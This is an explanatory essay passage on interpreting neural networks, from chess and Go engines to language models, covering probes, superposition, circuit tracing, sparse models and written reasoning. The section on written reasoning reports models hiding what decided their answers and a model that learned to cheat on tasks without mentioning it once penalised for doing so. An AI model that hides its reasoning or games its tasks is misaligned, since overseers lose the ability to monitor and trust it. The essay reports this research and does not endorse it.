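*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero no longer relied on a rotated or mirrored board being equivalent to the original, which is true in Go but not in chess. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could play all three games.

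These programs are simpler to describe than AlphaGo, but their moves are no easier to explain. AlphaGo's hand-designed features were among the few inputs with names, and anyone could count the territory at the end of one of its fast simulated games. In AlphaGo Zero, every evaluation comes from the network unless the simulation reaches the end of the game.

More of AlphaGo Zero's playing strength also came from its weights. On the Elo scale of playing strength, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with its search and 3,055 when it played its network's most probable move. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144, using a search that ran on 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo Zero's network could therefore play almost as well in a single pass as the older program could after a long search. Unlike a search, a single pass leaves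 no record except the numbers inside the network.

### Deep Blue's 36 billion positions

A program's moves can be hard to explain even if people wrote all its parts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in 1997 without a neural network. Silver and colleagues describe the standard design of such programs using the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading program that later adopted a small neural network. The program scores a position by adding up weighted features, such as piece values, king safety and pawn arrangement. Programmers designed the features and set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. To score a move, the program works backwards from the positions at the end of its search, assuming that each side always chooses its best move.

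According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions per second. At that rate, a three-minute search for one move covers 36 billion positions. A person who looked at one position per second without stopping would need more than 1,100 years to see them all.

The score of the chosen move comes from just one of those positions, and a chess player could understand its features in a minute. But Deep Blue chose the move because the alternatives scored lower, and the evidence for that is in the other positions. That evidence is sometimes easy to summarise, for example when every other move loses a piece. In a quiet position, there may be no summary, only small differences between a very large number of sums.

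People can badly misjudge why a program made a move. Near the end of the first game of its 1997 match with Kasparov, Deep Blue made a rook move that seemed to have no purpose, and Kasparov's team looked for a deep calculation behind it. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, later told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had left the program unable to choose a move, so it had played a legal one at random. The builders could discover this because they had written the rule for choosing at random into the code themselves.

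AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue. AlphaGo Zero ran only 1,600 simulations per move in its first training run, which a patient person could go through in a day or two. But that person would understand much less about each position than Deep Blue's builders did, because she would have only the network's estimate instead of a list of named features.

### Looking for chess concepts in AlphaZero

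Researchers have also studied what the estimates are based on. Chess suits this work because players already have names for many features of a position. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for these features in AlphaZero's network, leaving out its search. They used conventional code to calculate features of positions from human games, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. Some of the code came from Stockfish, and they wrote another 116 functions themselves.

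For each concept, they then trained a probe, a simple formula for predicting the concept from the network's internal numbers. AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers. The researchers limited how many of these a probe could use, so that it would read the concept from the network rather than compute it independently. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on new ones.

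Many of the probes worked. By the tenth block, a probe accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Another could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and it became more accurate in later blocks, which suggests that the network works out some of the opponent's possible moves without the search. The accuracy of many probes began to rise about 32,000 steps into a training run of a million, around the time the network's opening moves were changing rapidly.

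The probes did badly on some concepts, many of them involving pawns. Among the largest errors on Stockfish's score, there were 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's search continues until an exchange is over, so its formula can ignore a capture like this. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so its network has to allow for the capture. The researchers needed to know how the conventional code around the network worked to make sense of what the network had learned.

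A successful probe shows only that a concept is correlated with the network's activations. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the network might instead represent something that usually accompanies the concept, and that probing can't establish whether the concept affects the choice of move.

These probes could only find concepts that people already had. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports an attempt to find new ones in AlphaZero. The researchers kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it and an analysis of AlphaZero's games and human games indicated that it was new. Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and did better on further positions of the same kind. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to practice. The grandmasters saw examples but no definitions,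 so they may have become better at predicting AlphaZero's moves without being able to explain why those moves are good.

### Look-ahead inside the network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design, considers future moves even when it runs on its own, in a single pass. AlphaGo's design suggests that the networks provide something like intuition and the search does the calculating, but these experiments show that the roles overlap.

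The researchers used more than 20,000 puzzle positions with one clearly best sequence: a move by the player, a reply, and a second move by the player. Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could replace the numbers for one square with those from a slightly different position. Replacing the numbers for the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Blocking a connection that carries information from that square back to the square of the first move made the network much less likely to choose the correct first move. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

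Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers more than one line of play, though this varies greatly with the position.

These results don't fully explain how the network handles such puzzles. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that the network often reaches the solution and then plays a different move. They worked out which move it would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzle positions, the winning move ranked first in some earlier layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

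The tests from the earlier study gave similar results on these positions, so the look-ahead seemed to be working. In one puzzle, blocking the same kind of connection reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The problem appeared to come from the last few layers, which favoured safer moves, while most of the winning moves began a line that sacrificed material. When the researchers shifted the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones.

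They tested this explanation on only one network and can't say how its weights produce the caution. Even so, anyone who had found the look-ahead circuit and assumed it determined the move would have been wrong about thousands of positions.

The full program does better than its network here because, with enough simulations, the search finds the winning moves that the network rejects. It needs more simulations than it would with the probabilities from the second-to-last layer, because the selection rule delays exploring moves with a low *P*.

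### Losing to weak players

Search doesn't correct every mistake, however. KataGo is an open-source Go program that uses AlphaZero's approach and plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat it. Their program was otherwise a weak player, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its most effective strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo played as if the stones were safe until it could no longer save them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a player based on KataGo, without a computer's help during the games.

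More search made the attack less effective but didn't stop it. The attacking program still won most of its games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. The selection rule helps explain why. As long as the network rates the ring as safe, a move that protects it looks like a wasted turn, so the search runs few simulations of that move. The averages change only once enough simulations reach positions where the danger is obvious, and by then it may be too late to save the ring in the real game.

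Retraining didn't solve the problem either. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested a version of KataGo trained on positions with such rings, another put through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a program with a different network architecture. Some of these defences worked against the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. Go networks trained since then may be harder to beat.

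David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone, and that when the stones form a ring, the information travels around it and is counted more than once. This is consistent with the way KataGo loses. But an engineer can't find the part of the network that evaluates rings and correct it, whereas CrowdStrike's engineers could add a check on the length of a list. KataGo's developers could find the move where an evaluation went wrong, but to fix it they had to add examples to the training data and then test whether the network had learned what they intended.

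### Whether the search makes the network easier to understand

There is a good case that a network inside a search is easier to understand than a network alone. People can read the search code and test how well each network does its defined task, for example by comparing the value network's estimates with the results of games. Some explanations of a program's moves don't depend on the networks. If AlphaZero avoids a move because it allows checkmate in three, a chess player can confirm the checkmate using only the rules.

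The opposite view is that the search mostly combines numbers that nobody can explain. In a quiet position, every line ends with an estimate from the network, and 1,600 such estimates may be no more enlightening than one. The two parts are also hard to study separately, because the network learns from the search, looks ahead somewhat on its own, and makes up for things the search leaves out, as with the queen captures. An engineer who wants to explain a surprising move may have to understand both parts and how they affect each other.

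Whether the hybrid is easier to understand depends partly on what it is compared with. Adding a search to a particular network doesn't make its weights any easier to read, but it does let people explain more of the program's moves, especially those that lead quickly to a capture or checkmate. The case for the hybrid is stronger when the alternative is a network that plays equally well without a search, because that network would have to use its weights to compute much of what the search computes. Jenner and colleagues needed tens of thousands of puzzles and three kinds of experiment to show that Leela's network represents the move the player will make after its next one. A search tree stores that move explicitly, along with its number of visits and average result.

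## What has been recovered from inside large language models

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network gives a probability for every possible next token, and a short conventional program picks one before the next run. The model has no search tree that records the alternatives it evaluated. Most current models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to those numbers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP layers, made of units like those in the lamp network, work on each token separately.

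Anyone with a copy of the model's files knows the value of every weight and the exact formula that uses it. They can also record every activation (the number a unit produces for a particular input), change any of them, and rerun the model to see what happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who can see and move every atom. But researchers mostly don't know the algorithm the model uses. When a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", for example, they may not know where it stored the fact or how it looked it up.

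Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out such algorithms from a network's weights and activations. Its most ambitious goal, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), is a complete description of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode.

### Decompiling a program that had no source

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights correspond to the machine code, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the computer's memory. The program's variables correspond to features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French".

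Olah compares networks to compiled programs to answer the objection that networks have too many possible inputs for anyone to understand. A compiled spreadsheet program also has far too many inputs to test, but a reverse engineer can understand it because its machine code is a finite description of what it does with all of them. A network's weights are a finite description too. Olah still expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and thinks people who want a short explanation will be disappointed.

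Reverse engineers have succeeded with some quite large programs. By 2020, volunteers had reconstructed source code for the 1996 game Super Mario 64 that compiled to a byte-for-byte copy of the original. It helped that Nintendo had released a version compiled without the usual optimisations, which would have made the source code harder to reconstruct. Many of the recovered functions still had no meaningful names, but the exact match confirmed that the code was right.

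The volunteers were recovering source code that had once existed. Nintendo's programmers had divided the game into functions and variables, and a compiler had translated these by known rules. Olah's talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* starts from the usual stages of software engineering, in which people write down their goals, write source code, and compile it. A trained network has only the equivalent of the compiled program. A readable program that does the same thing may exist, but nobody wrote one, so researchers can't assume they will find it.

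Variables are another problem for the comparison. To understand `y = x + 5`, a reader has to know what *x* and *y* stand for, and a reverse engineer has to work this out from the program's memory locations. This is often manageable because a location usually holds one thing at a time. But Olah admits that many units in a network respond to several unrelated things. He thinks this is a more basic problem than a lack of modules, because a program written as one giant function would be difficult to understand, but one whose memory didn't divide into meaningful variables would be terrifying.

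### Three features in two numbers

The usual explanation for these units is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a combination of units. Suppose a network has only two numbers, *x* and *y*, in which to record three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is about football, and whether it contains a date. It can add (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for football and (−0.5, −0.87) for a date. On a graph, these are three arrows of equal length, spaced evenly around a circle. Later units can read the features with these formulas:

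- French: ReLU(*x*)
- football: ReLU(−0.5*x* + 0.87*y*)
- date: ReLU(−0.5*x* − 0.87*y*)

| Features of the text | *x*, *y* | French | Football | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| football | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| date | −0.5, −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and football | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when a text has only one of the features. With two, each reading drops to half, and with all three, the readings cancel out. These errors matter little if the features rarely occur together, as is the case for most pairs of topics. Using thousands of numbers instead of two leaves room for vastly more directions that barely interfere with each other. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks on artificial data and found that the networks arranged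 features this way when each feature was rare enough.

A researcher who looked only at *x* would find it positive for French texts and negative for texts that are about football or contain dates, which makes no sense as a single concept. Programmers also pack information tightly, for example by storing eight yes-or-no settings in one byte. But each setting has its own bit, so a reader who knows the layout can recover any combination of the eight exactly.

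To separate the features, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for hedging or hesitating. When the company amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may have a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them.

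### Methods tested where the answer was known

Explanations of language models are hard to check because nobody has the right answer to compare them with. Some researchers have therefore tested their methods on systems that people already understood.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested methods from neuroscience on a simulated processor in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). The processor was the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, and they simulated it starting up Donkey Kong and two other video games. When they removed one transistor at a time, some removals stopped only one of the games from starting. Engineers know that a transistor in this chip does a small general job, such as part of an addition, and only that game depended on the job. A neuroscientist who saw the same result in a brain might wrongly conclude that the removed part was specific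 to one behaviour. Other standard analyses detected real signals, such as the processor's clock, but didn't reveal how the chip was organised.

Three games are a crude set of behaviours, and finer tests might have given better descriptions. Still, the removal experiments gave repeatable results, and the obvious interpretation of those results was wrong. People who study language models also remove parts and see what breaks, so they could make the same mistake.

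Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2023, is a compiler that turns short programs in a readable language called RASP into transformer weights. One such program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x, and another sorts a list. The compiler keeps each variable in a known place, so researchers can check whether an interpretability method finds it there. Failing this test is a reason to doubt a method, but a method that passes may still fail on a trained network, because Tracr keeps the variables apart by default. Lindner and colleagues also compressed some compiled networks into fewer dimensions to study superposition.

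In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on a task that everyone understands, addition modulo 113, and then worked out how the network did it. Addition modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

The network turned out to be using trigonometry. It represented each number *a* by sines and cosines of the angle 2π*ka*/113 for a few values of *k*, and combined those for *a* and *b* with the identities that schoolchildren learn, such as:

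cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

For each possible answer *c*, the network then computed a score that was roughly a sum of terms of this form, one for each *k*:

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

The cosine is 1 when *c* is the right answer, but one value of *k* isn't enough to identify that answer reliably. With *k* = 14, an answer that is too large by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, almost a full turn. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. Adding the two cosines gives 2 for the right answer and about 0.01 for the wrong one. The network used five values of *k*, including these two.

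Nanda and colleagues confirmed the explanation by removing parts of the computation. The network failed without the frequencies that were essential to the explanation, but still worked without the others. So training can produce an algorithm that people can write down and check, even though no one designed it. But this network had one layer and performed one task, with only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and the researchers knew enough mathematics to recognise the algorithm. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues soon found that similar networks sometimes learn a different method for the same task, so an explanation of one network may not apply to another.

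### Tracing one answer through Claude

Language models also learn to add, but with weights that they use for all their other tasks too. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined addition and other tasks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The model used several rough methods at once. For 36 + 59, some features estimated the size of the answer, while others in effect stored the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave the answer, 95.

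To find such mechanisms, the researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers. The replacement has up to 30 million features, but only around a hundred are active at each token. They then drew a graph for a single prompt, with arrows from each active feature to the features and outputs it affected. For example, the model continued "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital" activated features for producing a D, "Analytics" for an A and "Group" for a G, and all of these contributed to the output. Finally, they suppressed or amplified features in the real model to check that its behaviour changed as the graph predicted.

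The replacement isn't an exact copy. In tests on a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident, so it was harder than average text. For each graph, the researchers added corrections that made the outputs match exactly. These appear in the graph as "error nodes", which affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. For one prompt that asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

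The first version of the method also left out how attention layers select which earlier words to use. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph attributed the next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally", but didn't show that attention selected that word because it came after "Aunt". When the model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945, the graph mostly showed that it chose B because B was the correct answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs a few months later.

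Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they published a simplified account of only part of the computation. A graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections, and tens of thousands often remain after software removes the less important ones. People then group the features by hand and label them. In the addition study, the researchers could check every possible input, and they found that they had mislabelled some features. For instance, they had thought that a feature for "6 plus 9" stood for any sum ending in 5. Features for refusing requests are much harder to define than sums, and nobody can list every input to check their labels.

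The method works outside Anthropic. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring features, published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. However, each graph covers only one prompt. Connections that hold across prompts would be closer to source code, but Ameisen and colleagues found them hard to understand in most cases.

### Training a model to be readable

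Circuit tracing tries to untangle a model that has already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained models at OpenAI to have fewer connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether text that began with a double quotation mark should end with a double or a single one.

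For each task, the researchers removed as many parts of the model as they could while the rest still did the task well. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One unit detected quotation marks and another recorded which kind they were. An attention layer then found the opening mark and copied the record of its kind to the end of the text.

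Another circuit determined whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The model compared the average number of opening brackets per token with a threshold, whereas a programmer would keep a count, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The researchers predicted that the model's method would fail on long lists. If the threshold were 0.1, two opening brackets in 10 tokens would average 0.2, above the threshold, but in 100 tokens they would average 0.02, below it. When the researchers tested long lists, the model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

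This is some of the best evidence that people can understand part of a language model as they understand code. Gao and colleagues used the mechanism to predict a failure on inputs they hadn't tried, which Creel would call functional transparency. But each of the three circuits they studied in detail took a researcher about a day, and they chose those three because the circuits looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of equal ability. The researchers don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They hope to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, or to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one to explain selected behaviours.

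More recently, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reported that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually. The same wasn't true of Pythia-70m, a small model trained in the ordinary way. This suggests that at least some of the difficulty of understanding networks comes from how they are trained rather than from what they have learned. It is not yet clear whether this would hold for a model that had learned as much as the leading ones.

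### Unspoken words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to read some of a model's activations as words, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated which change in the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They can then list the words that the activations at any point make the model more likely to produce, including words it never writes.

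In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. During the copying, the list showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The list showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" component of the activations with a "Rugby" one, the model answered "Rugby".

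The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which a small amount of information is available to many parts of the brain at once. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in how the model uses these word-like activations. Only about 25 are active at a time, and they account for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. But when the researchers suppressed them, the model did much worse on questions that take two steps, such as identifying a country from a clue and then answering a question about it. It could still write fluently and answer many multiple-choice questions. The model apparently depends on the workspace to pass on intermediate results and does its more routine processing elsewhere.

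For someone trying to read a network like a program, this is the closest thing so far to a list of named variables. It also takes little compute. But it lists words without the relations between them. If the list contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the reader has to guess that the model has worked out how many legs a spider has. Concepts that take more than one token are hard to find, and some lists make no sense to anyone. In one example, the model tracked the length of a line of text and broke the line at the right place, but the length didn't show up in the workspace. Because of limits like these, the paper doesn't claim that a company could catch every dangerous plan by monitoring the workspace.

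The method also doesn't explain what puts a word in the workspace in the first place. The paper is very new, and although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache wrote an outside commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They discussed the findings with one of the researchers while the paper was still changing, and it changed partly in response to their questions.

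### Whether full reverse engineering is the right goal

Amodei, who contrasts neural networks with software that people program, is optimistic about this research. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years, interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. He mentions an exercise in which one team gave a model a bad tendency and several others tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

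Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think years of work and a lot of money have produced few practical results. They doubt that anyone can compress a model, which may take up a terabyte, into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. People who study other complex systems, such as the weather or the mind, usually begin with large-scale patterns instead of the smallest parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott would like AI researchers to do the same, for example by finding and controlling the overall patterns of activity associated with honesty.

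The argument about compression is weaker than it looks, because nobody has an explanation that short of the Linux kernel either, and its developers manage by understanding the part they need. The more important question is whether researchers can do the same with a language model. They succeed on one prompt in four, with gaps in the explanation, which is far less than kernel developers are used to. Gao and colleagues say that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, mechanistic interpretability depends on the opposite view, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, which they call a conjecture.

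Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In March 2025 his team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple probes at recognising harmful requests, and it gave work on the autoencoders a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, he and his colleagues said they had moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks. They preferred to choose a practical problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it helped.

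This is fairly close to Amodei's position, since a tool can detect that a model is lying without explaining how the model works. Doctors used fever to diagnose infections long before they knew about bacteria. But such a tool gives people less than a programmer expects from understanding a program. If it has only been tested on known kinds of lying, nobody can be confident that it will catch a new kind.

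### Reading what the model writes

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, often in ordinary language. This seems at first to solve much of the problem, because anyone can read the text. The text also contributes to the answer, since the model reads its earlier steps as it writes the next ones. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the workspace harmed a model's answers to maths problems much less if the model could write down its steps.

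A model's written reasoning may leave out what decided its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. Explanations that models give afterwards can be wrong too. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. They had found that it instead combined a rough estimate of the sum with a memorised final digit.

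Conventional programs also produce readable traces. A programmer who wants to know the value of `total` can add the line `print(total)`, and the program will print the same number that it uses in the next step. The words a language model writes are not guaranteed to match the activations that determine its answer in this way. Developers can also weaken the match by accident. In 2025 OpenAI researchers found that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating on its tasks, it learned to cheat without writing about it. In September 2026 the company reported that written reasoning had become less reliable for monitoring.

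A model's written reasoning can still be very useful. If a model writes that it is going to fake a test result, a monitor can catch it without knowing anything about the model's weights. But the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that the model won't fake the result.

### What a maintainer could find out in a day

OpenAI's researchers spent about a day on each of their circuits. In the same time, a maintainer could study how a conventional program, such as a code editor, finishes a string by adding the matching quotation mark. Even if she had never seen this part of the code, she could search for the quotation mark character, find the function that inserts it, and read the conditions. She could pause the program there to see which functions call it and what values they pass. By the end of the day, she could probably list the cases in which the editor adds a quotation mark,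 change one of them, and explain what else the change might affect. The project's history might also show who added an odd-looking exception, and why.

The researchers learned something comparable about their sparse model. They could name the steps, and they knew that the nine connections were enough for the task and that the model did badly without them. But they knew this only for the text in their tests. On other text, some of the same units also responded to other things, and the explanation covered only nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's four main parts and the rest of the network. The model's developers had also made it easier to read, at great expense. With a commercial model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers who spent a day on a graph would have about a one in four chance of satisfactorily explaining one answer to one prompt.

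The maintainer's task is easier partly because the editor does much less. It can close a string, but it can't write the code that comes next. Her account could also be wrong, for instance if a distant part of the program changes a setting that the function depends on, as with the shared variable in the push-button lamp. But she can search the code for everything that changes the setting. The researchers can't do a similar search for everything else that could affect Haiku's choice of quotation mark, and some of the influences they do find will lead back to an error node.

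## The same task solved by a network and by a readable program

A code editor and a language model do such different jobs that comparing them can't show how much of the difficulty of understanding them comes from the kind of program and how much from the job. A fairer comparison uses one task that people have solved both with a neural network and with a program they can read. The network is unnecessary if the readable program performs just as well, but if it performs much worse, people have to give up performance to be able to read it.

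### Two ways to score a chess position

For about three years, the chess program Stockfish contained both a hand-written evaluation and a neural network that did the same job within the same search. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) lists the 13 concepts whose scores the hand-written evaluation added up, such as mobility, king safety and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop).

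Comments in the source code, archived by the Linux distribution Debian, explain most of the program's rules. For example, the program subtracts 55 points in the middle of the game, or 13 near the end, for a rook trapped by its own king. It doubles the penalty if the king can no longer castle. Any chess player can see why the penalty exists, but nothing in the code explains why it is 55 rather than 50. The developers tuned these numbers by having versions of the program play each other, so even in the readable evaluation, the main justification for some numbers was that they won games.

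Stockfish added the network in August 2020. According to Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation*, it beat the hand-written evaluation by about 93 Elo points in a test of 60,000 games, which means it scored about 63% of the available points. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes an early version with about 10.5 million weights in its first layer and only 17,500 in the rest. Its inputs are plain facts, such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on f4". The first layer turns the facts that hold in a position into 256 numbers for each player, and three small layers turn those into a score.

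Lipton's test is whether a person can follow the steps by hand, which for this network is possible but slow. Scoring one position takes roughly 33,000 additions and multiplications, or about 90 hours at one every ten seconds. The person would then know the score but still not know what any of the 256 numbers stood for.

Pálsson and Björnsson tried to explain the network's scores for 100,000 positions as a weighted sum of the 13 old concepts. The best sum accounted for less than half of the variation in the scores. When they looked at positions where the two evaluations favoured opposite sides, the network was generally better at judging threats that take several moves to carry out. The hand-written rules often exaggerated the danger to a king from a rook or queen that could attack it at once. The network seems to have a better way of judging king safety, but they couldn't say what it is.

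The network's skill with threats probably comes partly from its training. The developers had the old version of Stockfish search ahead from millions of positions, then trained the network to predict the resulting scores without searching. It therefore learned to estimate the score that the readable evaluation would give several moves later.

Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation in the summer of 2023. In *Remove classical evaluation*, they explained that it made up about a quarter of the program's code but added only about 2 Elo points. They had hoped it would suggest new inputs for the network, but it hadn't. By then, according to the *Syzygy tablebases* page of Stockfish's documentation, the old evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, enough to lose four of every five game points.

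In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, someone who works on ShashChess, a related program, objected that the old evaluation had a dozen factors that matched the way people think and that users could switch on and off. Stockfish was already better than any human player with the old evaluation, and that version might still be more useful to a chess teacher.

People still choose the network's inputs. Stockfish's developers added inputs that describe threats in release 18, then removed the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns in release 19. In their tests, each release was more than 40 points stronger than the one before. But these inputs are only named facts about the position, and the network determines how much each one matters.

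### Copying a network into a decision tree

Another approach is to train a network first and then copy its behaviour into a readable program. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama did this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) for controllers, which are programs that repeatedly choose an action, such as moving a paddle up or down.

The simplest method is to record the network's actions and fit a decision tree to them. But the tree will make some mistakes, which lead to situations the network never got into, so the tree has no examples of what to do there. The researchers' algorithm, VIPER, therefore lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in each situation, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree, repeating this many times. It also gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would do more harm, because a small tree can't get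 everything right.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Running with a simulated two-legged robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. A tree with three nodes consists of one test and two actions, so a single if-statement could do the job of the network that balanced the pole. In Atari Pong, though, the tree had an easier task. The network worked from the pixels on the screen, while the tree received a short list of numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. Somebody had to provide a program that found the ball in the image.

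The researchers could also repair a tree by hand. Using a checking program, they found that when the ball in simplified Pong started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could waver and miss it. They looked through the tree, found a group of situations in which it chose a clearly bad action, and added a test at the top to handle them. KataGo's developers had no comparable way to fix its mistakes with rings of stones. However, the network that the tree was copied from didn't have the Pong flaw, so the copying had introduced it.

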